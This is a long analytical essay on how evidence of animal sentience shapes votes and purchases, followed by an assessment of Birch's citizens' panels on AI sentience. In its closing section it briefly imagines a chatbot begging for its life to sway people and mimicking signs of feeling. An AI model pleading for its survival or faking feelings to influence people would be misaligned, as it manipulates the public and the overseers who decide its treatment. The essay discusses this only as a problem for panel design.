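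The right to appeal cannot replace a debate about whether an experiment is worthwhile. An appeal requires legal skill, and it doesn't help people who object to an experiment that the law permits. According to KKT, seven of the ten appeals that commission members had brought by 2020 concerned primates, so laboratory mice may gain little from a similar right elsewhere.

Researchers also have an advantage in appeals. The commission and its members could not be parties before the Federal Supreme Court, according to Bundesgericht's *Urteil 2C_421/2008* (2009). The 2006 dispute over the macaques reached that court only because the researchers had lost in the canton and appealed. When the three members lost in 2017, they could not appeal further.

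## Does evidence of sentience change people's decisions when protection has a cost?

People take evidence of sentience into account if changing only that evidence changes how they think an animal should be treated. For example, stronger evidence that lobsters feel pain should make people more willing to pay for stunning them before cooking. If only the price of stunning rises, people may decide it is no longer worth paying for, but they have no reason to think that lobsters feel less. Experiments can test this because researchers can change one thing at a time. Many things influence a ballot result at once, but ballots involve real costs, which most experiments leave out.

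In experiments, people who learn that an animal is intelligent become more eager to protect it, though the effect may be weaker if they eat that animal. Wanting to eat an animal also makes people rate its mental abilities slightly lower. American voters have approved welfare rules that raised their own food prices, but rejected bans that would have cost most of them almost nothing. Beliefs about animal minds therefore seem to explain only part of what people decide.

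### Rating an animal's mind before eating it

Expecting to eat meat can change what people believe about animals. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, asked 120 students at an Australian university to rate a cow or a sheep on 18 mental capacities, from hunger and pain to imagining and reasoning. About 20 minutes later, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them, the students wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards, and others expected to taste an apple. They then rated the other animal.

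On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students who expected meat. It barely changed among those who expected an apple, from 4.40 to 4.38. Both groups had just written about how animals become meat, so writing about that alone can't explain the fall.

A fall of about a quarter of a point is small, and the average combines pain with much more doubtful capacities such as reasoning. A student could have become less sure that sheep imagine things while remaining certain that they feel pain. Bastian and colleagues do not report the capacities separately, so the result shows that appetite affects beliefs about animals' minds in general, but not whether it affects beliefs about their sentience.

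In a simpler experiment, the same researchers showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a lamb in a field, and described one as moving to fresh grass and the other as going to slaughter. The students rated the animal going to slaughter lower. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with 959 American meat eaters and got the same result. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) ran two looser versions in which people first chose a meat dish to cook that week. Some then saw a picture of an animal being slaughtered, and others only read about it.

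Psychologists usually report such differences as an effect size, d, which is the difference divided by how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The published effect sizes are not comparable, because the first two teams divided by how much the change varied from person to person, and the third divided by how much the ratings varied. The last column of the table gives all of them by the third team's method, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

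| Experiment | People | How they learned of the slaughter | Rating without and with slaughter | Published d | Comparable d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | Text | 4.30, 4.08 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | Text | 4.81, 4.66 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | Text and picture | 4.84, 4.64 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 117 | Text and picture | 4.94, 4.76 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
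| Tan and colleagues, second study | 115 | Text | 5.01, 4.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The effect seems real but small, at about 0.15 in the larger studies. It was too weak to detect in the group that only read about the slaughter (last row), although the difference between that group and the one that saw the picture could be due to chance. Neither team repeated the experiment with the plate of roast meat, so the best evidence that appetite itself changes beliefs still comes from one group of 120 students.

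If people lower their ratings to protect a habit, those most attached to meat should lower them most. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in their second study but not in their first. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status, but eating beef affected beliefs about the cow's mind only indirectly.

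Simply thinking of an animal as food may lead people to judge it less capable of suffering, even if they don't eat it themselves. Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of "Food Animals"* describes a study in which Americans read about tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea. Those who learned that local people eat tree kangaroos judged the animals less capable of suffering. Hardly any of the participants can have eaten tree kangaroo, so personal habit can't be the whole explanation.

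### Clever pigs and clever tapirs

People can accept that an animal has a sophisticated mind without caring much about it. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, told people how intelligent an animal was and measured how much they wanted to protect it. In their first study, 59 Americans read about trablans, an invented species that scientists on another planet were thinking of eating. Of those who read that trablans used tools and learned rules, 94 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 61 per cent of those who read that trablans could do neither. Meat lovers did not differ significantly from people who ate less meat or none.

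In this case, people clearly changed their judgment because the evidence changed. But the evidence was about intelligence, not feeling, and no one had to give up anything to spare an imaginary animal.

Piazza and Loughnan gave 143 British pork eaters a text that described pigs, tapirs or trablans as more or less clever than dogs. Everyone also read that people farm the animal for food and treat it cruelly. Participants then rated how guilty they would feel about this and how wrong it was to eat the animal. The table shows their average scores out of 100, where a higher score means more moral concern.

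| Animal | Described as less clever | Described as clever | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 44 | 53 | 0.38 |
| Tapirs | 62 | 78 | 0.71 |
| Trablans | 54 | 77 | 1.06 |

Piazza and Loughnan's conclusion that intelligence did not matter for pigs is too strong. Concern for pigs did rise by nine points, and with about 24 people in each group, a rise of that size could be real or due to chance. When the researchers tested directly whether intelligence mattered less for pigs than for the other animals, they found no significant difference. The descriptions also made less difference to how intelligent people thought pigs were. People who read that pigs were dim still rated them as brighter than trablans described as equally dim, presumably because they already knew something about pigs.

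Their third experiment supports the conclusion better. Of the 117 participants, some read about pigs' intelligence and gave their own view, while others predicted the view of a bacon lover called John. Reading that pigs were clever raised people's own concern from 33 to 43, which could be due to chance, but raised the concern they expected from John from 29 to 60. They seemed to think that the evidence ought to raise a pork eater's concern, yet it hardly raised their own. However, they also knew that John had a pet dog, and the text compared pigs with dogs. That comparison might well affect a dog owner more than other people, which may be partly why they expected more concern from John.

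The strongest result in these experiments is the preference for some species over others. In a preliminary study, 89 people read that an animal was highly intelligent, whatever its species. Pigs scored 49, trablans 74 and tapirs 78. The gap between pigs and tapirs has an effect size of 1.12, several times larger than any effect of appetite on beliefs about minds. British survey respondents also ranked species in an order that the evidence on sentience doesn't explain, but the experiment goes further by holding the description of the animal's intelligence constant. It doesn't show why pigs scored lower. The participants' culture eats pigs, but they may also have found tapirs more exotic or assumed they were rare.

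People may also avoid reading the evidence. In an unpublished study of 120 people that Piazza and Loughnan mention, those more committed to eating meat were less interested than the others in reading about pigs' intelligence, but just as interested in reading about dogs' intelligence.

### Voting against the eggs one buys

In 2018, most California voters approved Proposition 12, which required eggs sold in shops to come from cage-free hens, but most of the eggs they bought came from caged hens. Economists call this mismatch the vote-buy gap. There was an earlier example in 2008, when about 64 per cent of California voters approved another measure on cages. According to Bovay and Sumner (2013), specialty eggs made up only 3.8 per cent of the national market when the government began counting them in 2010.

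People who would vote for a law to protect hens but not donate to the cause are not necessarily unwilling to pay. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about social problems for which they could donate money, support a law, or both. Most chose a combination. Nearly 20 per cent would vote for a law but not donate. AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from the American association of agricultural economists, reports that most of this group wanted someone else to pay. Others thought government would do a better job than charities, or that taxes were a more practical way to raise money. The choices were hypothetical, and a law on eggs differs from a law funded by taxes because everyone who buys eggs pays for it.

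A person might sensibly vote to ban caged eggs but still buy them, because the law would protect far more hens than one shopper can. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, report that the average Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays, and that cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen. Someone who switches to cage-free eggs pays about $34 more a year to keep one hen out of a cage. If the law raises prices by the same amount, a Yes voter also pays $34 more a year, but the law frees the hens that supply 40 million people. Someone who thinks freeing one hen is worth less than $34 a year, but freeing tens of millions is worth more, will vote for the ban and buy caged eggs until it takes effect.

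The size of the gap between voting and buying depends on the data. Vukina and colleagues find that 62 per cent of voters in the average precinct said Yes and that 15 per cent of eggs sold were cage-free, a gap of 47 points. In a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, Woolley (2026) uses the statewide Yes vote of 63 per cent and estimates that 25 per cent of consumers bought cage-free eggs, a gap of 38 points. The price figures are less certain, because the thesis gives an average premium of $1.06 per dozen but lists average prices of $5.02 and $3.53 for the two kinds of egg, a difference of $1.49.

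Woolley also tested whether cost affected the vote. A simple comparison of precincts showed no effect, perhaps because people who care more about hens also live where cage-free eggs are more expensive. After correcting for this, Woolley found that people who bought ordinary eggs were less likely to vote Yes where the law would cost them more. Where such buyers are evenly split between Yes and No, the estimate implies that each extra dollar of cost per year reduces the Yes vote by about 1.6 percentage points.

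By the same model, the median voter valued the law at about $20 a year, of which $17 was for the change in how farmers keep hens generally and not for the voter's own eggs. These amounts depend on voters having had a fair idea of how the law would affect local prices. The $17 may also include the satisfaction of voting for a kind cause, which seems to have helped the Swiss initiative on cow horns.

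Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers sold people real snacks, including cookies made with caged or cage-free eggs, and then let groups vote on banning the caged-egg cookies. About 80 per cent of those who had just chosen a snack made with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. This is evidence against the idea that the gap between votes and purchases exists only because many Yes voters never buy eggs.

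Clear labels narrowed the gap between votes and purchases, so some people had apparently not noticed what they were buying. Even with clear labels, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. When the ban left only the more expensive cookies, between 22 and 43 per cent of those who had bought a cookie bought none, depending on the version of the experiment.

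If people vote for bans because a law helps more animals than one purchase does, the gap between votes and purchases should be larger in larger groups. The researchers compared groups of about five and about fifty and found the opposite. Lusk suggests people may have different preferences as voters and as shoppers. Vukina and colleagues still prefer the explanation based on the number of animals. The experiment is a weak test of that explanation, because a ban that covers fifty cookies spares hardly more hens than one that covers five.

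The gap shows that sales are a poor measure of whether people believe hens suffer, although opponents of the Swiss factory farming initiative cited sales after the vote. A Yes voter who buys ordinary eggs may believe hens suffer but think that one shopper can do little about it.

### Four American ballots

The table compares California's rule on space for farm animals with a similar law in Massachusetts and with two local proposals that failed in 2024.

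| Place and year | Proposal | Yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals that cannot turn around or stretch their limbs | about 78 |
| California, 2018 | Allow the sale of eggs only from cage-free hens, and set minimum space for breeding pigs and veal calves | 63 |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Make large livestock farms close or shrink within three years | about 15 |
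| Denver, Colorado, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city from 2026 | about 36 |

Cost to consumers doesn't explain the results. Voters passed the two state laws, which raised the price of food that nearly everyone buys, and rejected the Denver and Sonoma County measures, which would have affected consumers less. The Denver measure would have closed only one slaughterhouse, a lamb plant with about 160 workers, and shops could still have sold lamb from elsewhere. Few people in Sonoma County would have noticed a change in food prices, because most of their food comes from outside the county.

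The costs of the local proposals would have fallen mainly on people whom voters could name or even meet. A worker who would lose a job, or a family that would have to sell its herd, makes a stronger campaign story than a few extra cents on an egg. The state laws spread their costs among millions of shoppers, and many of the farmers who had to change their practices lived in other states. Basel-Stadt's 2022 votes on farm animals and primates fit this pattern.

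The proposals also differed in what they required. The Massachusetts and California laws regulated how farmers keep animals but let them continue farming. The Denver measure would have ended slaughter in the city, and the Sonoma measure would have ended farming above a certain size. A voter who thinks people may eat animals if they treat them decently could support both state laws and oppose both local measures. On this reading, the votes were consistent, because the voters applied a condition like those many Britons attach to animal research.

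Money and organisation may also have mattered. The campaign for the law outspent its opponents in both states, while the opponents spent more in Sonoma and Denver. Party politics explains less. Vukina and colleagues cite research that found more support for the Massachusetts law and California's 2008 measure where more people voted Democratic, but Sonoma and Denver are strongly Democratic too.

On the same day, Denver voters also rejected a ban on fur sales, though by a smaller margin than the slaughterhouse ban. Few people buy fur, and the ban would not have closed a large local employer. So what voters would have to give up and the threat to jobs cannot explain every defeat, and some voters may just have disliked bans.

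Beliefs about sentience explain these results even less well. Bastian and colleagues list chickens among the animals people think have less of a mind, yet voters in two states protected hens, while Denver voters refused to protect lambs. Such beliefs may have influenced individuals, since nobody surveyed the same voters about animal minds before each ballot, but they can't have determined the overall pattern.

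### Habit, human priority or missing evidence

One explanation for these decisions is that people discount animals' minds to protect a habit. If so, they should rate animals' minds lower when they are about to eat meat, and evidence of sentience should affect them less when it concerns animals they eat. The experiments support both predictions, though the first effect is small and some of the comparisons supporting the second are doubtful.

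The theory is much weaker as an explanation of votes. A drop of 0.15 or 0.2 on a seven-point scale is unlikely to turn many supporters of a law into opponents. Many Californians bought caged eggs and voted against cages, so they did not seem to need to believe that hens feel nothing. The theory may apply better to people who feel accused. Bastian and colleagues themselves suggest that most meat eaters feel no conflict during an ordinary meal, because years of eating meat have already settled how they see the animals.

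Another explanation is that people accept that animals feel but rank human interests higher. Their decisions should then depend on how much people stand to lose, not on whether they believe the animal suffers. This fits the British preference for medical over cosmetic testing, the Swiss voters who objected to human power over animals but still rejected the ban on experiments, and the cost effect Woolley found in California. It could also fit Denver, if voters put the workers' jobs first. But it doesn't explain why pigs score so far below tapirs, since neither animal is human.

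People may also lack evidence they can use. If so, clear information should change their decisions, particularly about animals they know little about. It did for the trablans, and clear labels reduced the vote-buy gap in the cookie experiment, though most of the gap remained. In the pig experiments, people understood the text and rated the pigs as intelligent, but showed only a little more concern for them.

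The information voters lack may have little to do with sentience. Many Swiss No voters believed that the law already protected farm animals well enough. A description of what the law allows might have corrected that belief, but a scientific report showing that hens feel pain would not have.

The second explanation, that people accept sentience but put humans first, accounts for the largest share of the voting evidence. Habit adds a small bias that experiments can detect, and missing information seems to matter most when it concerns how people treat animals now or whether a ban would work. This ranking is tentative because none of these experiments varied both the strength of the evidence and a real price, so we don't yet know how much more people would pay to protect an animal after learning that it is more likely to feel pain.

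### Is putting people first a mistake?

Critics such as Peter Singer call it speciesism to give an animal's suffering less weight merely because the animal is not human, and compare this to racism. If they are right, voters who accept that animals are sentient but still choose the human interest are often making a moral error. But many thoughtful people defend giving humans priority, and they can do so without denying that animals feel.

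One defence of favouring humans appeals to loyalty. A parent may rescue their own child before a stranger's without believing that the stranger's child feels less pain. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people may favour human beings in a similar way, without claiming that humans matter more to the universe. This view protects every human, including those with severe cognitive impairments, because it depends on belonging to a community rather than on mental ability.

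Another defence of favouring humans is that they usually have more at stake. A person who dies of cancer may leave behind children, unfinished plans and people who depend on them. Someone can therefore think a human's death is a greater loss than a mouse's, even if both can feel the same pain. This argument would be weaker where human and animal lives differ less in these ways.

Critics reply that racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind. Defenders answer that people of all races can share a common life, make claims on one another and hold one another responsible, which mice cannot do. Critics then ask about infants, who can't do these things either, and defenders return to infants' bonds with other people. Evidence about animal minds won't settle this argument by itself, because both sides can accept the same facts about what mice feel.

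A considered preference for humans has limits, because giving people priority does not mean that any human gain outweighs any amount of animal suffering. It can justify testing a cancer drug on mice more easily than keeping hens in cages to save a few dollars a year. It does not justify caring less about pigs than about equally clever tapirs, or thinking less of a sheep's mind when about to eat lamb, since a person's loyalties and appetite do not affect what the sheep can feel.

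## What can citizens' panels on AI sentience learn from the animal cases?

Citizens' panels on AI sentience can learn a lot from the animal cases about how to put a hard moral question to lay people, but little about what evidence to show them when the being that might suffer is a computer program. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed that citizens' panels help decide how cautious society should be about AI systems that might be sentient. As of December 2026, no panel seems to have taken up the question.

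### Birch's division of labour

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) gives experts and citizens different jobs. Experts decide whether a being is a "sentience candidate". A candidate's sentience must be a realistic possibility, and the evidence must be rich enough to show what might harm it and which precautions might help. Citizens then decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* recommends replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the practical question of whether a system is a candidate, an "investigation priority" that needs more research, or neither. Birch classes adult insects as candidates, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only as investigation priorities.

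Birch keeps experts out of the second decision to avoid what he calls the "tyranny of expert values". In March 2020, British government advisers recommended closing schools to slow the spread of COVID-19. Their advice assumed that a shortage of intensive care beds would be worse than the harm to children. Birch objects that a few scientists made this trade-off for the whole country, though he doesn't say they were wrong. He thinks ethicists would be no better placed to make it, because they can explain a conflict of values but have no special authority to settle it.

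Elected politicians would keep the power to make laws. But elections rarely depend on such questions, and AI systems, like animals, don't vote. Referendums are hard to repeat whenever the evidence changes. Still, Birch suspects that a country may one day need one on welfare protection for AI, because the consequences would be so large.

Birch's panel would have at least 150 members, chosen at random to reflect the population. Over six days, they would hear evidence together and discuss it in groups of 10 to 25. On the first day, they could vote to add members who speak for affected groups, which might include AI systems. The panel would then apply four tests to each proposed measure.

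| Test | What experts explain | What the panel decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Which rights the measure would restrict, and what other harm it might do | Whether it departs too far from shared values to consider further |
| Adequacy | How far each option would reduce the risk | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Reasonable necessity | What the adequate options would cost, and whom | Whether the costs can be justified to those who bear them |
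| Consistency | How society treats similar risks, and what new risks the measure would create | Whether to change the measure or past practice where they conflict |

If no permissible option can make the risk acceptable, the one that reduces it most passes the adequacy test.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience shows how the tests might work. It would probably pass the first test, since delaying useful inventions violates nobody's absolute rights. It could also pass the second, since Birch thinks some kind of moratorium is probably the safest way to remove the risk. The third is harder to pass, because a ban on research with a clear route to sentience would cover some very simple programs but miss large language models, and extending the ban to those models would cover almost the whole industry.

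Birch leans towards licensing instead. Companies would have to justify risky work to independent reviewers and publish any behaviour by their systems that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal. To test for consistency, a panel might ask why a country that lets people boil crabs alive should protect a program that may feel something.

### Can a panel do this job?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, doubt that a panel can be both representative and well informed. They argue that 150 people can't hold a conversation, that the science is too technical for most of them, and that whoever shortens the list of options beforehand has already made part of the decision. Each policy and each kind of being would also need its own panel, which would have to meet again when new evidence appeared. But they also find the obvious alternatives unappealing,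 including a general vote and leaving the decision to politicians or scientists.

The small groups address the first complaint. Birch would prevent experts from controlling the agenda by publishing the options in advance and letting outside groups force the panel to consider others. He saw this problem in Climate Assembly UK, where experts drew up the options. Ninety-nine per cent of its members supported better forest management, but this committed them to very little. At the 2019 election, the Conservatives had promised to plant 30 million trees a year and Labour had promised 100 million.

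Birch's reply on competence rests partly on his experience answering participants' questions in the Nuffield Council's dialogues on genome editing. He reports that they deferred to specialists on science but often disagreed with them about values. This is encouraging, but it is one invited expert's impression, not a test of what participants understood. Participants' confidence in their own understanding would be no better as evidence. Most Swiss voters found the 2022 initiative on animal experiments easy to understand, even though their government could not say exactly what the initiative would ban. The number of panels remains a serious practical problem.

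Critics also expect human members to favour humans. Vera-Espinoza and Esquivel-Marín argue that panels' bias against other species would reduce precaution to managing harm, even for animals that undoubtedly feel. Adenitire similarly worries that Birch's whole method, which seeks agreement among very different moral views, may produce the lowest standard that everyone can accept. Adding members to speak for animals or AI may not help much, because the panel can choose not to add them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that if insects had a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of human sentience, allocating seats by the likelihood and degree of sentience and by population would give insects about a hundred representatives for every human one.

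Birch replies that any decision to represent more interests must come from people themselves if the public is to trust the result. The animal cases suggest that lay people will sometimes support much stronger protection. More than 90 per cent of the RSPCA's assembly backed most of its recommendations for stronger protection, though the charity had shaped the agenda. But three-quarters of Basel-Stadt's voters rejected a right to life for primates. People may accept higher standards for other beings, but not limits that human interests can't easily override.

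The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose criticism Birch discusses, worries that everyone outside the panel would have to defer to a decision without having heard the evidence or followed the argument. If a panel became convinced that the law should make everyone vegan, the public would have no good reason to go along with it. Birch answers that panels would only advise, and would work from a principle most people already accept, that society should take proportionate steps to avoid causing needless suffering. If a panel recommended an AI moratorium to a government elected on a promise to invest in AI, he would put the matter to a referendum.

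Wandrey and Halina argue in *Sentience and society* that Birch does not account enough for the values within science itself. Their point applies to the first stage of the procedure, because experts who call sentience a "realistic possibility" have had to decide how much evidence is enough. Żuradzki asks for a fuller justification, area by area, of Birch's view that overlooking sentience is usually a worse mistake than wrongly assuming it. The costs of wrongly assuming it vary widely. Stunning lobsters is cheap, whereas Birch himself thinks that halting AI research could sacrifice enormous economic gains.

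In *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*, a reply to Wandrey and Halina and another critic, Birch (2025) says the book is about decisions that force people to draw a practical line between the sentient and the non-sentient. Someone has to choose where to draw that line, so a panel should hear what standard of evidence the experts used and how their verdict would have changed under a stricter or looser one.

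### What people believe about AI sentience

In a 2023 US survey, Anthis and Ladak (2024) found that one in five adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it. A person can hold both views, wanting nobody to build sentient AI but wanting it protected if somebody does.

Question wording matters as much in surveys about AI as in surveys about animals. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most Americans attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to large language models. That majority could include people who think consciousness very unlikely. The overview also notes that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things.

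*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reported that about half of the public, and about half of people who work with AI, strongly rejected the idea that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. Among those who work with AI, 42 per cent strongly disagreed that AI will ever need protections like human rights, 17 per cent disagreed less strongly and 21 per cent were neutral, which leaves at most about a fifth who agreed.

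Support is higher when the question assumes that the AI might be sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), both groups supported welfare protections for potentially sentient AI and wanted safeguards early, but disagreed about timing and definitions. None of these results shows what people would give up to protect AI. The Swiss factory farming initiative also had majority support until voters had heard several weeks of argument about prices and imports.

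Specialists may be further from the public on AI than on animals. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the researcher Lucius Caviola discusses a survey of experts on digital minds. They put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that someone will create them at 73 per cent. Caviola found these estimates surprisingly high and thought most people would be even more surprised. A panel's briefing would need to explain how the organisers chose their experts, because people who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to believe in them.

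### The panels held so far

Citizens' panels have discussed AI, but there seems to be no published account of one on AI sentience or welfare. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) describes 60 randomly selected people who met for three weekends and produced nine messages about AI in Europe. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held a four-day assembly in 2025 on people's concerns and expectations about AI, after surveying the region's residents.

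Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the most useful model for measuring change. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions. The organisers compared the results with control groups, which the British dialogues on animals did not have.

These panels show that lay people can spend several days on AI policy. They don't show that a panel could handle a question where experts disagree about whether there is anyone to protect. Xiyue (2026) points out in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a general belief in deliberation doesn't settle which AI questions suit an assembly. Birch's four tests haven't been tried in a panel of this kind either. Birch has applied them to the border and school closures of the pandemic only on paper and in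 hindsight.

### Putting the question to a panel

Organisers should ask separately whether a system might be sentient, what people would owe it if it were, and how much they would give up to provide that. In the Swiss vote on cow horns, both sides tended to agree that dehorning hurts, so the result was little evidence of what voters believed about pain. Similarly, a London School of Economics article on animal sentience notes that people who recognise that chickens can suffer don't necessarily buy higher-welfare products.

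Birch would leave the question of sentience to experts, but organisers should still record what members privately believe. Participants in the 2010 British dialogue accepted human cells in animals' brains largely because they thought the animals' minds would stay the same. A panel might likewise approve an AI product only because its members assume the product feels nothing. Organisers could ask members what they would decide if the chance of sentience were 5 per cent and then 50 per cent, with the cost of protection unchanged. They could then keep the chance fixed and raise the cost. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would help separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the cost.

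Panel members also need options between doing nothing and banning everything. Swiss voters gave far more support to restricting animal experiments in 1992 than to the sweeping ban proposed in 2022. For AI, the options could range from a duty to publish possible signs of sentience, through licensing and bans on particular kinds of research, to a general moratorium. Legal rights should be a separate option from welfare rules, because Basel-Stadt's voters supported better conditions for farm animals but not rights for primates. Each option needs enough detail, because a vague one can win near-unanimous support, as better forest management did.

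A briefing should state who would benefit from an AI system and how likely the benefit is. One sentence about the purpose of research raised acceptance in the 2010 British survey, but some participants in the dialogue turned against work on monkeys when its benefits seemed distant. The phrase "AI for medicine" could raise acceptance as "for medical research" does if nobody explains how much of the work will help patients. Birch notes that large language models have immense commercial value. A program that copies an animal's nervous system cell by cell has little commercial value, but might one day replace experiments on living animals. Panel members might find replacing those experiments a more worthwhile purpose than commercial use, even though the copied nervous system is more clearly a sentience candidate by Birch's criteria.

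Someone independent should check any claim that existing rules already protect AI. Many opponents of the Swiss factory farming initiative trusted a law that allowed the barns they objected to. A panel should learn what the law requires, what it permits and who enforces it. Even a rule that sounds generous may give little protection. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes giving AI that may be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch replies that in a country where laboratory rats have no protection, AI could end up with none either.

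A panel's final report should include the reasons of members who lost the vote. In 2010, some British participants presented a consensus that didn't exist. Birch's procedure ends with votes and recommendations that a secretariat drafts, with no provision for a minority report. Adding one would partly answer Lafont's objection, because people outside the panel could follow the arguments on both sides. A later panel could also check whether new evidence had strengthened the minority's case.

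Panels need some power beyond giving advice. In the 2013 dialogue on openness, participants won a firmer promise about publishing images, but the final text weakened it again. Governments could be required to answer a panel's recommendations by a fixed date and explain any delay, much as an EU court has required the Commission to keep its timeline on cages up to date. If a country licensed risky AI research, lay reviewers could also have the right to appeal against a licence, as the minority on Zurich's animal research committee does.

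Birch says that lay members of British animal review boards sometimes feel marginalised and unsure of their role, and he hopes the four tests would put them on equal terms with experts. The tests might improve the discussion, but members who can always be outvoted also need a way to act after losing a vote.

### Where the analogy breaks down

These lessons are mostly about how people reason and how institutions treat them, so they should apply to AI as well as to animals. The cases differ mainly in the evidence. A large language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, including descriptions of pain and of what makes them believable, whereas an injured fish that rubs its lips on the tank has not learned what convinces humans that something is in pain.

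A system can reproduce the usual signs of feelings without having them, even if nobody intends to deceive. Birch calls this the gaming problem. For example, researchers at Imperial College London programmed a robotic patient to show pain on its face when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The expression is useful for training but is not evidence that the robot feels pain. A company could also train a chatbot to deny having feelings, and the denial would not be evidence that it has none.

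Cleverer questions don't solve the problem, because a language model may have learned how to answer them from human writing. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing whether an AI system easily grasps ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies, which they thought would come naturally to a conscious being. For a language model, the test would require withholding all writing about such ideas, which would deprive it of the data it needs to work. Birch therefore wants researchers to look inside the system for processes that are important in theories of consciousness, though he wrote in 2024 that they did not yet know how to do this.

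A panel on AI should therefore not treat a conversation with a chatbot as evidence of what the chatbot feels. An undercover film turned many British participants against animal research in one afternoon, and a chatbot that begged for its life could be just as persuasive. But the film showed what had happened to real mice. If organisers use such a conversation, they should explain how the company trained the chatbot and what instructions it had received.

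Animals and humans also share an evolutionary history and similar bodies, which makes it reasonable to interpret some of their behaviour in the same way. CRB, a research ethics centre at Uppsala University, discusses a thought experiment by Birch and Kristin Andrews about a robot rat whose brain copies a real rat's neuron by neuron. They argue that if the robot passes the same tests as the rat, people would be inconsistent to reject signs of pain in the robot that they accept in the rat. The philosopher Kathinka Evers replies that the change from carbon to silicon may need more attention. Language models are much less like rats than the robot is, so the case for their sentience depends even more on disputed theory.

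People may also worry about the wrong AI systems. In the experiments on animal minds, descriptions of intelligence increased people's concern, especially for unfamiliar animals. Birch warns that intelligence and sentience could be less closely linked in AI, so that a crude copy of an animal's brain might feel something while a highly intelligent chatbot felt nothing. A panel that is shown only the chatbot may never think to ask about the brain copy. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) also uses the animal case to identify psychological, social and economic influences on how people see AI. People attribute less sentience to AI than to living things, which could lead them to neglect both the chatbot and the brain copy.

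Animal welfare standards don't carry over to AI, because there is no settled science of what would be good or bad for a program. European scientists could tell policymakers how a cage harms a hen, but nobody knows what the equivalent of a cage would be for a language model. Animal research committees spend much of their time making experiments less painful, and an AI panel would have little basis for doing the same. Birch's adequacy test requires an estimate of how far a measure would reduce suffering, which the panel's experts could not reliably give. For now, the panel's options would be limited to rules about what companies may build, what they must investigate and what they must disclose.

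Birch argues that regulation should anticipate credible future systems instead of waiting until one becomes a sentience candidate. This is a reason for a panel to meet early, but its members would then have to take an unfamiliar possibility seriously. In 2010, some British participants refused even to imagine an animal with greater intelligence.

AI companies also control much of the evidence. Campaigners can film a pig farm and a vet can examine the pigs, but outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data or study how its models work. Birch cites a cancer-screening program that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* without the code, and critics complained about the lack of detail. British researchers who want to experiment on animals must explain their plans in confidence to independent reviewers, and Birch proposes similar reviews for AI.

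Without access of this kind, a panel could read the rules for AI but not check whether companies followed them. Its members would have to rely on trust, as many Swiss voters did when they judged conditions on farms. *The Sentience Readiness Index* cites research showing that people who trust AI companies tend to oppose regulation, while those who trust the government tend to favour it. A panel's verdict might then depend more on whom its members trusted than on what they had learned about the systems.
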